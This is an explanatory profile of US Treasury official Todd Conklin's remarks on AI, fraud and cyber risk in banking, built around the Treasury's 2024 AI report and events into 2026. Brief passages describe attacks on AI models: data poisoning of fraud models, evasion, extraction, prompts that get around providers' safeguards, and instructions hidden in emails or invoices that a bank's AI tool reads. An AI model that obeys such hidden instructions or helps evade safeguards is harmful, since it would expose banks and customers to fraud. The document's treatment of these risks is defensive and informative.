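# Todd Conklin's public remarks on AI, fraud and cyber risk in the financial sector

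## Who is Todd Conklin, and where did he speak about AI?

Todd Conklin is an American civil servant who in 2024 was both chief AI officer and deputy assistant secretary for cyber at the US Department of the Treasury. In the cyber job, he ran the office that works with banks, insurers and other financial firms to secure their systems. That office led the work on the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (the Treasury AI report), published on March 27, 2024. Over the next few months, Conklin presented the report's findings to bankers and the press, and most of his known remarks on AI date from then.

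By then, banks had for years used machine learning to flag suspicious payments and spot intruders. Generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio, video or code resembling its training data, was new. It can write phishing emails for fraudsters and make deepfakes, which are synthetic audio, images or video that convincingly imitate a real person. The Treasury staff who interviewed the industry found no agreement on what "artificial intelligence" meant. One participant preferred "augmented intelligence", to stress that people still had to make the final decisions. It therefore helps to check whether a speaker in this debate is using "AI" to mean an older fraud-scoring model or a chatbot.

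### From sanctions to cybersecurity

Before he turned to AI, Conklin was an investigator at the US Secret Service and an intelligence officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and then joined the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers American sanctions. The fullest account of his career, ASU+GSV Summit's speaker page *Todd Conklin*, dates his arrival there to 2007, while the trade site ExecutiveGov gives September 2010. The speaker page is probably right, because it also lists him as a liaison to a counter-narcotics unit in Afghanistan from 2010 to 2011, so the later date looks like the start of that posting. He later became the sanctions office's attaché to Mexico and Central America, and then a deputy associate director for choosing sanctions targets.

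He then moved into data and technology, serving as chief data officer of the Treasury's terrorism and financial intelligence arm and chief information officer for its intelligence platforms. He also worked on a central system for analysing the department's sanctions and anti-money-laundering data. Later, while running the cyber portfolio under Deputy Secretary Wally Adeyemo, he designed the Treasury's strategy against ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The strategy combined new guidance for the cryptocurrency industry with targeted sanctions.

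This history may explain why he later talked about AI so often in terms of who holds the data, and why he wanted government intelligence to reach private firms faster. This is a guess based on his CV, and he doesn't state this connection in any of his published quotations.

The closest precedent for the AI work was a Treasury report on cloud computing from February 2023. The department set up the Cloud Executive Steering Group, which brought financial executives and regulators together, to act on the report. Conklin discussed the report at an Atlantic Council event on July 17, 2023, which Grace Dille covered for the trade site MeriTalk. He said many small institutions had almost had to move to the cloud "before they were even ready as an organization". He wanted cloud companies to reconsider the "shared responsibility model", under which the provider and the customer each secure part of the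 system, because small institutions could not find the specialists to do their part. But he said the Treasury was not "beating the cloud providers over the head". A year later, Adeyemo called the steering group "a proven model", according to ExecutiveGov.

Conklin announced his two titles on LinkedIn in January 2024. Only the AI role was new, since he already headed the cyber office. MeriTalk described the AI role as helping to develop and oversee the use of AI inside the Treasury, so his public remarks about banks relate mostly to his cyber job.

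### The Treasury's role and the industry groups

The cyber office's full name is the Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection (OCCIP). It carries out the Treasury's duties as the "Sector Risk Management Agency" for finance, the federal department that coordinates the sector's protection, as the Department of Energy does for energy. The White House updated the policy behind this arrangement during Conklin's round of AI talks. On April 30, 2024, it issued a national security memorandum on critical infrastructure that replaced a 2013 directive, as OCCIP's Laura Bate pointed out in *Coordination on Critical Infrastructure Protection at the U.S. Treasury*.

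Conklin's role in coordinating the sector let him share intelligence, bring people together and make recommendations, but he could not order a bank to change how it used AI. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and state regulators supervise most American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines national banks, is formally part of the Treasury but supervises them independently. Similarly, the Treasury's press release for its AI report, *U.S. Department of the Treasury Releases Report on Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity* (2024), states that the report imposes no requirements and neither endorses nor discourages the use of AI.

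OCCIP's main industry counterpart was the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), a non-profit founded in 2002. Its members are trade associations, companies that run shared financial utilities, and the most critical financial firms. In 2024 its chair was Deborah Guild, head of technology and security at the bank PNC, and its vice chair was Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association (ABA). The ABA represents banks of every size. Benda (2024), in *Testimony of Paul Benda*, told a Senate committee that the banking industry employs about 2.1 million people.

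These ties affect how to interpret Conklin's remarks, because he was mostly talking to people whose cooperation he needed but could not compel. The ABA hosted three of his known appearances, its magazine reported on all three, and one of its executives helped lead the council that contributed to the Treasury's report.

### How the Treasury AI report came about

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, on October 30, 2023. One clause gave the Treasury 150 days to publish a report on best practices for managing AI-specific cybersecurity risks at financial institutions. The Treasury published it on March 27, 2024, one day before the deadline.

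With so little time, the staff worked through existing channels. Members of the cloud steering group and several FSSCC committees helped them reach people. In late 2023, the staff held 42 in-depth interviews with financial firms ranging from global banks to local banks and credit unions, and with technology companies, data providers, consultants, trade associations and sellers of anti-fraud software. The FSSCC's research committee let Treasury staff join its discussions with experts. In February 2024, it also finished a paper on the uses and risks of AI in cybersecurity and fraud, which the Treasury printed as an annex.

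The order asked only about cybersecurity. The Treasury added fraud because criminals increasingly commit it through gaps in security, and because banks' long use of AI against fraud holds lessons for managing AI's risks elsewhere. About half of what Conklin later talked about was fraud.

The department also did not address consumer and investor protection, disparate impact (harm that falls more heavily on one group, even without intent), or financial stability. It surveyed the existing rules and left wider regulatory questions for later study.

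The U.S. Treasury cautioned that the findings reflect participants' perceptions and are not "an authoritative assessment of actual AI usage". Forty-two conversations in a sector of thousands of institutions are a reasonable way to find out what worries people, but they cannot show how common a practice is or whether a tool works as well as its owner believes.

The report closes with ten next steps, starting with a shared vocabulary for AI. The Treasury's press release lists them in a different order, with two items about the disadvantages of small institutions first. The release quotes Nellie Liang, the under secretary for domestic finance, but not Conklin, and no Treasury release that quotes him has surfaced. The closest is a short notice from September, the U.S. Treasury's *Deputy Secretary of the Treasury Wally Adeyemo's Meeting with Bank Policy Institute* (2024), which records that Conklin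 and Adeyemo met bank chief executives to discuss cybersecurity but does not quote Conklin.

### Where he spoke

His known appearances from the report's publication onwards are these:

- **March 27, 2024:** a 31-minute podcast interview, TRM Labs' *US Treasury Focuses on AI Challenges and Opportunities with Todd Conklin* (2024), from a blockchain-analysis company.
- **April 18:** an ABA press briefing with Guild and Benda, the subject of CyberScoop's *Treasury official* and ABA Banking Journal's *Banking sector, regulators announce joint effort to address AI risks* (2024).
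- **May 2:** "AI Day" at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, with a transcript in the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024).
- **May 9:** a two-sentence statement in an announcement by Cloudflare (2024), an internet infrastructure company, about sharing the Treasury's threat data with banks.
- **June 6 (probable date):** an ABA webinar on Project Fortress, the Treasury's cybersecurity programme for financial institutions, which Williams (2024), in *Fortifying the financial sector from cyber threats*, wrote up in October.
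- **June 11:** a panel at an ABA conference in Seattle, reported in ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Department AI chief encourages bank feedback on the technology* (2024).
- **June 12:** an episode of the podcast Cyber Focus, McCrary Institute's *Treasury’s Cyber Defenses and AI Future with Todd Conklin* (2024).
- **April 29, 2025:** a presentation listed on the website of the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity gathering. Its title is unknown, and so is whether he gave it.

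Williams does not date the webinar he describes, so the June 6 date comes from the ABA's schedule, which listed a Project Fortress webinar that day. CyberScoop called the April briefing a virtual event, while the ABA Banking Journal placed it at the association's Washington headquarters and ran a photograph of the speakers. Probably the speakers were in the room and some reporters dialled in.

The CFTC's website lists Conklin as a member of its *Technology Advisory Committee*, and the futures-industry association FIA reported that he outlined a playbook on cyber risk for the private sector at an earlier meeting. Opening AI Day, Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero said he would discuss the Treasury's finding, from its interviews, that financial institutions were already using the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. She also named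 him as one of the drafters of a committee report on responsible AI in financial markets. The CFTC published a word-for-word transcript of the afternoon. The two podcast pages have no transcript, but the McCrary Institute's page highlights five short quotations from him, while TRM Labs' page highlights none.

The general banking press adds little about Conklin. American Banker's *How AI can raise morale for employees and 'break them free'* covered AI in government and quoted Brian Peretti, the Treasury's deputy chief AI officer.

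The record is thin, so it is easy to make mistakes about who said what. In its story on the Seattle panel, the ABA Banking Journal reported "roughly 50" interviews for the Treasury AI report, but there were 42. Conklin or the reporter may have rounded up, but the sentence is a paraphrase, so we can't tell which. The host, Frank Cilluffo, said the most quotable line on the McCrary Institute page, that nobody can "do cyber today" without an appreciation for AI.

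Direct quotations are therefore the safest evidence of Conklin's views. A reporter's summary is a good guide to the gist of a remark, but not to its numbers or emphasis. Conklin's office led the Treasury AI report and he promoted it, but it is a department document that staff based on interviews and wrote with the industry's help. It shows what the Treasury was willing to publish, and Conklin may have put a given point more strongly or cared about it less. The same caution applies to the CFTC committee's report, which had about a dozen drafters.

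### What happened afterwards

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, to remove barriers to AI development. The revocation had little direct effect on the Treasury AI report because the department had already delivered it and it contained no rules to repeal.

It is less clear when Conklin left, because no public notice of his departure has turned up. Williams still gave him both titles in October 2024. By September 2025 the chief AI officer was Paras Malik, who prepared the department's new AI strategy, *U.S. Department of the Treasury’s AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Malik, 2025). Conklin must have given up the AI post between those dates. The RSA listing does not narrow that period, since conferences also invite former officials. In 2026 the U.S. Treasury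 was still quoting Malik as chief AI officer, and another of its releases that year named Cory Wilson as deputy assistant secretary for cybersecurity, so different people now hold the two jobs that Conklin had combined.

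## Did he think AI helps attackers or defenders more?

Conklin did not compare how much AI helps attackers and defenders in any of his published quotations. He came closest at the ABA briefing in April 2024, where, as CyberScoop reported, he credited AI with a "significant reduction" in fraud at some of the biggest American institutions. He wanted the smallest institutions to have "the same advantage from a defensive perspective", so he evidently thought AI was already helping defenders, or at least those that could afford it.

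He gave no figure, named no bank and did not specify which kind of AI he meant. The claim probably comes from the interviews for the Treasury AI report, in which firms assessed their own systems. Some of the world's largest banks said they employed hundreds of AI developers and had cut fraud significantly, and one large firm estimated that it had cut fraud by half.

His office's forecast was more pessimistic. The U.S. Treasury thought criminals with new AI tools would probably have the advantage, "at least initially", because they would outpace and outnumber their targets. But it also reported that many industry experts believed firms could manage most of these risks as they manage those of other IT systems.

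The remark and the forecast are compatible because they cover different things. Conklin was describing results at a few very large banks, which presumably relied mainly on older machine learning trained on years of transactions. The forecast was that newer tools, including generative AI, would spread to criminals who could attack any of the sector's thousands of institutions. A big bank can lose less to fraud while criminals take more from everyone else. The experts' view also fits an early lead for attackers. A phishing email written by a chatbot still works only if somebody clicks on it, so the old defences still apply, even if there are many more emails to stop.

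### What each side gains

Criminals mostly gain speed and polish. With a language model, they can write a fluent email in a language they don't speak and use a wealthy customer's social media posts to make it convincing. They can also copy a bank's entire website to collect passwords.

Generative AI also lets attackers alter malware quickly. Traditional security tools look for signatures, which are known patterns in malicious code, so a slightly altered program is more likely to get past them. Many of the people the Treasury interviewed thought generative AI would help only with less sophisticated malware, at least at first.

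Faster discovery of flaws could matter more. When somebody finds a flaw in a bank's software, the bank has to patch it before a criminal works out how to exploit it. Developers and security testers have AI tools for finding flaws, and criminals can use the same tools. If AI speeds up both finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them, criminals may attack before the bank has patched its software.

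The few major providers of generative models said they had built in safeguards against misuse, but Treasury staff cited research in which carefully worded prompts got around them. Still, most of the financial institutions said that most successful real-world attacks had so far relied on tricking people or faking an identity.

AI helps defenders catch attacks that have no signature. The newer tools learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, rather than matching code against a list. An employee's account that suddenly copies thousands of files at night stands out even if every program involved is legitimate. Intruders sometimes use a firm's own administration tools to avoid setting off the older alarms. Banks told the Treasury that they had added this kind of detection to their firewalls, intrusion detection systems and the software that protects individual computers.

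Fraud detection has likewise moved from fixed rules and lists of blocked accounts to models that learn from past cases. The Treasury also cited a 2023 IBM study in which organisations that used AI and automation for security detected data breaches sooner, and the breaches cost them less. But organisations that buy such tools probably have better security in other ways too, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

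Banks were much slower to use generative AI. They told the Treasury that it was expensive and very hard to validate for work where errors are costly. A criminal has no such problem, since he can send a thousand emails and lose nothing if 999 fail. This seems to me the best reason to expect attackers to gain first.

The models that banks use for defence are also targets, because they depend so heavily on the data that goes into them. Treasury staff described four kinds of attack. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself, for example so that a fraud model treats a certain kind of theft as normal. In data leakage, the attacker queries a finished model in ways that expose confidential information. In evasion, the attacker designs an input to get a desired output, such as a fraudulent payment that the model scores as safe. In model extraction, the attacker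 sends a model many queries and uses the outputs to build a working copy. Only a few of the institutions had started to examine attacks like these.

### Deepfakes and invented customers

None of Conklin's published quotations mentions deepfakes, though he may have discussed them on the two podcasts. This account gives his office's view instead. Financial institutions consistently told the Treasury that sophisticated impersonation was one of their main concerns about criminal use of AI.

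Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, later explained how the fraud works in *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity* (Barr, 2025). A criminal starts with a short recording of the victim, and a model learns to reproduce the person's tone, inflection and turns of phrase. For video, Barr said, most systems pair two models, one trained to generate fake images and the other to detect them. Training them against each other improves both until the fakes are hard to tell from real footage.

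The criminal then calls the bank. If the bank recognises customers by voice, a good enough clone will match the voice on file. The U.S. Treasury thought criminals could imitate a customer's typing rhythm too. It also warned that a live video conversation with a client the bank already knows may no longer be enough to prove identity.

The Treasury AI report describes two cases in which fraudsters instead impersonated executives. In 2019, fraudsters reportedly used a clone of a chief executive's voice to ask a British subsidiary to pay a supplier. The company lost nearly $250,000, and a later attempt to get more money failed. In 2024, a Hong Kong employee of another company transferred $25 million to fraudsters posing as its chief financial officer. Barr identified that company as the British engineering firm Arup and said the fake executive had appeared in a video meeting.

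In both cases the clone fooled a colleague, and a real employee asked for the payment, so the bank's software had nothing to detect. Even a perfect identity check would have let the payment through. Barr said banks should also examine who receives a large or unusual payment. He also described a much simpler defence. When someone imitated the chief executive of Ferrari, including his southern Italian accent, another executive asked a personal question that only the real man could answer, and the fraud failed.

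Criminals can also invent a customer by combining personal details from several real people into a synthetic identity. They open accounts in that name, behave like an ordinary customer while building a credit history, then take out a large loan and disappear. The U.S. Treasury cited a survey by Wakefield Research in which 87% of the companies had lent to synthetic customers, and 61% of those had approached the fake customer with an offer. But the survey's sponsor, Deduce, sells fraud-prevention tools, and the researchers could not tie the recent growth in this fraud to AI. The Treasury's main cost estimate, $6 billion for American lenders, dates from 2016, long before criminals had today's generative tools. So synthetic identities were already a serious problem, and in March 2024 the argument that AI makes the problem worse was a reasonable prediction with little data behind it.

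Treasury staff preferred to verify identity with methods that do not depend on how a person looks or sounds, such as physical security keys and passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a device. They noted that federal standards-setters had advised years earlier against codes sent by text message. Barr had more confidence in biometrics and wanted banks to adopt facial recognition, voice analysis and behavioural checks to detect deepfakes. The Treasury's approach looks safer for logging in, since a more convincing clone of a voice or face does not help a criminal who lacks the key. Barr's tools are more useful as a second layer, for flagging a suspicious call.

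### The evidence since then

The prediction about fake identities held up within months. FinCEN (2024), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, said in an alert on November 13, 2024, that reports of suspected deepfakes had risen since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts with identity documents apparently made with generative AI, and used the accounts to launder money from other frauds. Banks often caught the fakes only on a second review, sometimes because a reverse image search led to an online gallery of AI-generated faces.

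FinCEN still recommended live audio or video checks, although it accepted that criminals could generate answers in real time. It reasoned that a live exchange may expose inconsistencies, and that some fraudsters try to avoid one by claiming repeated technical glitches or playing recorded video through a webcam plug-in. This is a little more optimistic than the Treasury's warning about live video, but both imply that a bank should not rely on video calls alone. FinCEN gave no count of the reports, and some of the rise in reports may have come from banks learning what to look for.

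Barr said in April 2025 that deepfake attacks had risen twentyfold in three years. That figure comes from a press release by Signicat, which sells identity checks, and it counts attempts rather than losses. His explanation of why attackers have an edge is more useful. They can try many victims at little cost and need only a few successes, while a bank must review and test each new defence before using it, and one failure can be very expensive. By this reasoning, attackers would keep some of their advantage even if banks had the same AI models, because banks would still have to review and test their defences.

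In 2026 attention moved from fraud to attacks on the banks' own systems. In April, Anthropic began a tightly controlled release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, according to the company, could disable parts of the internet and large financial firms. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* confirmed that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had called leading Wall Street figures to a meeting about it. Several experts, some of whom sell fraud prevention or payment services, told Axios that fraudsters were already ahead of the banks. One remedy they proposed was to make passkeys compulsory, so the Treasury's 2024 advice was still current and many banks had evidently not fully followed it.

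Bessent later described the meeting as "less dramatic" than it had seemed, in an interview that PYMNTS's *Bessent Warns of Threat of AI-Powered Bank Account Hacks* dates to May 3. He still called the model "a step change in the power of one large language model" and expected other companies to follow, according to Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*. The department has also continued to argue for defensive AI, with one official saying in a 2026 U.S. Treasury release that the financial system becomes less secure when institutions cannot deploy tools that improve fraud detection.

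In September 2026, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued that AI favours attackers because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had by then been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

That changed within weeks. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software meant for authorised security testing. In 2024 the Treasury had predicted that attackers would reuse defenders' tools this way. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new, which supports the experts who told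 the Treasury that AI risks were mostly familiar.

The American warning, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), came on December 5 and describes "largely automated cyberattacks" on several critical sectors since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the FBI calls ordinary AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. Among the targets, the FBI singled out government and law enforcement rather than finance, so this is only indirect evidence about banks.

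Conklin's office was therefore right about the direction and most of the methods, but it underestimated the pace. Its interviewees expected AI to help with simpler malware at first, and most of the criminal uses it listed had a person directing each step. By late 2026, attackers were automating several stages of a break-in, from scouting a network to removing its data. The suggestion that attackers would have the edge "initially" also looks weaker now, because officials still thought they had it two and a half years later. The forecast has not strictly failed, since the Treasury never predicted when defenders would catch up.

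The advice to manage AI risks like other IT risks needs a similar correction. It still identifies the right weaknesses to fix, but a security team that waits for a person to approve each response may now be too slow. The FBI recommends that systems automatically cut off stolen credentials and isolate infected machines, and that staff review the decision afterwards. But it advises that a firm's own AI tools should not be able to start a payment without human approval if they are exposed to outside material, because criminals can hide instructions in an email or invoice that the tool reads.

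## Why did he worry most about small banks?

Conklin feared that small banks would miss out on the defences large banks were gaining from AI. None of his published quotations sets out the whole argument, but his remarks and his office's report point to three disadvantages. Small banks have less money for security, they see too little fraud to train good detection models, and they depend on vendors whose systems they cannot inspect. Only the point about vendors is available in Conklin's own words. The point about money comes from a reporter's paraphrase of him, and the detail on data comes from the Treasury AI report and from Benda.

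At the April 2024 briefing, CyberScoop reported, Conklin said the sector had done "very well" at narrowing the cybersecurity gap between large and small lenders. Three weeks earlier, his office had described a different gap, in the ability to build AI systems in-house, that appeared to be widening. A small bank can buy a firewall, and since 1999 it has been able to get warnings about hackers through an industry body, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, but it cannot buy a decade of its own fraud records to build an AI system with.

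Conklin also had reason to think that trouble at a small firm could spread. On the McCrary Institute podcast in June 2024, he said his office had been leading the analysis of an incident in which a "small entity had an outsized impact". The published quotation ends there and doesn't name the entity, which may or may not have been a bank. His office's report described a sector linked by electronic systems with "innumerable entry points", so a weak firm can expose others connected to it.

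### Money and skilled staff

Some larger institutions were spending more than $1 billion a year to secure their systems, according to Williams's paraphrase of Conklin at the ABA webinar on Project Fortress. Conklin said federal officials worried that local and community banks would not keep pace as costs rose.

The figure covers all security spending, not just AI, and he didn't name a bank. A bank with hundreds of thousands of employees also has far more to protect, so the total alone doesn't show that small banks spend too little. But much of the cost is fixed. Developers need roughly as much time to build a fraud model for a small bank as for a large one, and the small bank must spread their salaries over far fewer payments.

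One firm told the U.S. Treasury that it had about 400 employees working on AI for fraud prevention, more than many community banks employ. AI companies said larger firms had approached them with thousands of possible uses. Smaller firms said they lacked the IT resources and the expertise to develop models, and relied entirely on outside providers. The skills shortage extended to the lawyers and compliance staff who have to judge the risks of what a bank buys.

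Treasury staff thought the capability gap was "not insurmountable" for firms that could move to the cloud, where they could rent computing power and tools. Early adopters might also help other firms learn faster. But firms that rent the tools still need specialists to run them safely, which was Conklin's worry about the cloud in 2023.

### Too little fraud to learn from

To train a fraud model, a bank needs many known frauds as well as many payments. In a hypothetical example where one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a bank that handles 10 million payments a year sees 10,000 frauds, while a bank that handles 20,000 sees 20.

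Both banks have to set aside some cases to test the model. If each sets aside a fifth, the large bank tests its model on 2,000 frauds and the small bank on four. At the small bank, one lucky catch raises the measured detection rate by 25 percentage points, so the test is almost useless. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because a model that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time. The small bank has even less data on rare scams. If a new trick accounts for 1% of frauds, the large bank sees 100 examples a year and the small bank can expect one every five years.

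Smaller institutions told the Treasury that even if they solved their other problems, they would have too little data for their own anti-fraud models. Money alone would therefore not close this fraud data divide. Benda said much the same at the April briefing.

By contrast, the large firm that estimated it had cut fraud by 50% trained its models entirely on its own historical data. The Treasury didn't say what period the estimate covered or how much fraud the firm had to begin with, so the figure is weak evidence of what other banks could achieve.

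Treasury staff then predicted that the blocked fraud would probably move to "more vulnerable corners of the sector", such as smaller institutions. This is plausible, since a criminal who fails at one bank can easily try another. But the staff did not measure any movement of fraud between banks, and no later study measuring it has turned up. Such a study would have to compare fraud losses at large and small institutions before and after the large ones adopted these models, and allow for the general rise in fraud. Some criminals may also have given up or moved to targets outside banking, in which case only part of the blocked fraud would have moved to small banks.

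Several interviewees saw a further risk that the sector would consolidate towards larger institutions with the data and staff to use AI. This was also a forecast, and a fall in the number of banks would not confirm it, because small banks can disappear for many other reasons.

### Vendors that small banks cannot inspect

A bank that cannot build an AI model has to buy one. Institutions of every size told the Treasury that they bought at least some of their AI for security or fraud prevention, and many said their vendors got the AI from another company. Some complained that vendors' descriptions of products did not match the bank's own understanding of how they worked. A large bank can keep control of testing and monitoring by building its own system, while a small bank mostly has to rely on what the vendor tells it.

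Financial institutions suggested a standard description for generative AI products, similar to a nutrition label. It would state what data the developer used to train the model, where that data came from, and what happens to anything the customer submits. Guild, the FSSCC chair, acknowledged at the April briefing that not everybody would care about such labels, but she saw value in knowing when a model "stopped being trained". This matters for fraud because old training data does not include the latest scams.

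Conklin said the labels would be "really significant" for small institutions, which rely on outside data sources and still have to explain their systems to regulators. In CyberScoop's account, he referred to "the Regulatory Oversight Committee," which the article identifies as an international body of more than 65 regulators and other authorities. That is probably a misreading, because the international committee of that name oversees identification codes for companies and financial trades and does not examine American banks. He more likely meant the banks' own supervisors.

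The labels would only partly solve the problem he described. Explainability means a system can consistently give the reasons for its output, and a bank cannot learn from a list of training data why a model blocked a particular payment. The Treasury AI report treats explainability as a separate problem, and there seemed to be no comprehensive framework for testing and auditing it. The proposed label also covered generative AI, while banks' fraud detection relied mainly on older machine learning. Still, a small bank could learn from a label whether a vendor planned to train on its customers' data, which it could hardly discover by itself.

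Treasury staff hoped to build on the "software bill of materials", a list of the components in a program. In its updated standard, CISA asks vendors to list every component, including borrowed code, but *Bank tech vendors need to start writing nutrition labels* (Pape, 2026) reports two researchers' view that today's tools cannot produce such a list. A full account of an AI model's training data is probably even harder to produce, since a developer may have gathered the data from very many places.

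Without labels, a bank can at least ask. At the Seattle conference in June 2024, Conklin pointed bankers to the report's questions for vendors, according to the ABA Banking Journal. A bank should ask a vendor to:

- disclose where its products use AI, and give notice of changes;
- describe how it handles the model and data over their lifetime, and name any underlying models from other companies;
- explain how the system could affect customers, and how the bank can explain this to them;
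- describe its security practices, including how it finds and patches flaws.

He also said, in the journal's paraphrase, that a bank should have one person or party able to drive AI matters across the organisation. The article links this advice to the FSSCC's recommendations. The Treasury's own chapters, however, list a single AI lead as only one of several arrangements. Other institutions gave the job to the technology or security chief, a specialist centre or the board. A single lead seems the most practical choice for a small bank, which is unlikely to have enough specialists for a centre, and it gives vendors and examiners someone to deal with.

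The questions are useful only if the vendor answers them. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), a trade group, told the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) that banks may have little bargaining power with a provider they critically rely on. Two years after Conklin's advice, larger buyers were having trouble too. Several firms at a Treasury roundtable on April 27, 2026, said vendors may adopt AI tools without telling their customers, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The firms also wanted clearer expectations about their vendors' suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers, because the firms had little control over either.

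### Could banks pool their data?

Conklin said core providers, which supply the central software banks use to run accounts and transactions, had "a significant role to play" in closing the gap between large and small institutions. He said the Treasury and the FSSCC had brought "multiple core providers" into their discussions. A core provider serves many banks, so it could train one model on all their data. In the illustration above, 500 small banks with 20 frauds each would together have 10,000 cases, as many as the large bank.

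The drawback is that a bank becomes even more dependent on its core provider. ICBA warned that a bank can become captive to a provider, and some smaller institutions told the Treasury that they had trouble getting their own data from their providers. A flaw in a shared model could also affect hundreds of banks at once. But these banks already depend on a core provider for their basic operations, so refusing a shared fraud model would leave them still dependent and with weaker detection. The arrangement therefore looks worthwhile if a bank can take its data when it leaves. In September 2026 four federal agencies proposed guidance on third-party risk and issued a statement on community banks' dealings with core providers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

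Banks could also share fraud data directly, as they already did with data on cyberattacks. Fraud data raises a harder privacy problem because it contains customers' transaction histories and personal behaviour. Past cases may also over-represent some groups, and a shared model could repeat that bias at every bank using it. Firms told the Treasury that anonymising the data could help. It probably could help with training, since a model can often learn a pattern without customers' names. But a bank trying to stop a payment needs to know which account belongs to the suspected fraudster.

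The ABA was planning an exchange for that second purpose. Benda gave the example of business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a hacked or imitated email account to get a company to send money. The victim's bank would alert other banks to the receiving account in near real time, and they would add the warning to their own risk scores and stop further payments. The ABA expected to launch the exchange in the first half of 2024, according to American Banker's *Treasury accuses banks of 'insufficient data sharing' on fraud*. The ABA eventually wanted to admit every institution covered by Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act, which lets financial institutions share information about possible money laundering or terrorist financing.

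It is unclear whether the exchange opened on time, and no figures on its results have turned up. Even if it works well, a warning about one account is different from the large archive of past cases that a model needs. The Treasury thought the government's historical fraud reports could contribute to such an archive. It also assigned Conklin, then its chief AI officer, to assemble an anti-fraud "surge team" from across the department to use all the information it held. The department had some experience, since one of its bureaus had credited an improved detection process that used AI with recovering over $375 million.

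At the April 2026 roundtable, banks still wanted regulators to help them share more information about cheque fraud, and they wanted more legal protection when sharing personal data to fight crime. Some participants also suggested sandboxes, or safe test environments, where smaller firms could try out AI. Benda had raised the same idea two years earlier while appearing with Conklin. The discussions were to inform recommendations by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which was set up in 2010 to identify risks to the financial system. The industry has an interest in reducing its own liability, but its requests suggest that the fraud data divide remained.

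Small institutions also had reason to feel overlooked that month. Bessent and Powell met the heads of the largest banks to discuss frontier AI models, and the Financial Access Initiative asked in a commentary when community banks and credit unions would be invited to such talks.

### A shared check on vendors

Progress has been more visible on vendors than on fraud data. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that by August 2026, executives were calling for regulatory standards to address the added risk as community banks relied on vendors for AI. The FDIC was already working on a plan, though the idea was older than Conklin's remarks. In 2023, the FDIC's Travis Hill proposed reviving an earlier scheme for a standards body that would give technologies a "seal of approval", the ABA Banking Journal reported.

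The draft plan *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (July 2026) describes how this could work. A vendor would volunteer a product, and an independent assessor would test it against common standards. If the product met them, the programme would issue a certificate and list the product in a registry. Many banks could then use the same assessment instead of each repeating it. Under the draft, a certificate would be a "green light to consider" a vendor, and a bank could still choose a vendor without one.

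The provision on supervision may be the most valuable one for a small bank, because examiners would accept the certificate as part of the bank's checks before hiring a vendor. But the bank would still be responsible for managing the vendor afterwards, and the certificate would not protect it if it managed the vendor badly. Mittal (2026), in *The FDIC's fintech certifications end where partnership risks begin*, objects that certification cannot account for the particular risks of two companies working together. The draft leaves those risks to each bank, so small banks would save work on the initial checks but would still need people who understand the system once it is running.

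The FDIC worked on the plan with trade groups including the ABA and ICBA, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). On November 24, 2026, the ABA Banking Journal reported that the agency had joined state bank supervisors in endorsing a new private non-profit to set voluntary standards for bank vendors. This is almost certainly the Third-Party Assessments and Standards Council, which looks like the July plan under a new name. Jaeger (2026) covered the council's launch two days after the ABA Banking Journal's report, in *New standard-setting body created to streamline how financial institutions assess third-party technology*.

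The July draft would allow certificates for individual models, but it has no specific requirement to disclose AI training data. The council could add one, which would bring the certificates close to the label Conklin wanted. Because participation is voluntary, small banks would benefit only if the vendors they depend on, especially the core providers, took part.

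## What did he want government and banks to do together?

Conklin wanted government and banks to start fixing problems they had so far only identified. At the ABA briefing on April 18, 2024, he said they had cooperated but "did not materially address these challenges together in a regulatory manner". He said this had now changed and that the sector had a model for its toughest problems, "from cloud to AI and beyond", ABA Banking Journal reported.

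Conklin could not regulate banks, so his phrase "in a regulatory manner" is odd, and the article does not quote him explaining it. The cloud project is the best clue to what he meant.

### The cloud project as a model

The Treasury launched the Cloud Executive Steering Group in May 2023 and had it report to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the FSSCC and the regulators' coordinating committee (Treasury Department, 2023). Cloud companies took part alongside the executives and regulators. The regulators' committee, which has 18 federal and state members, led some of the work and the FSSCC led the rest.

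In July 2024 they published guides to using the cloud securely. The Treasury Department (2024) wanted to bring this material into regulation, oversight and bank examinations, which is probably what Conklin had in mind. If regulators help write the advice, a bank that follows it has some reason to expect its examiner to approve. But the guides offered "effective practices" rather than new rules, so calling them "regulatory" overstated their force.

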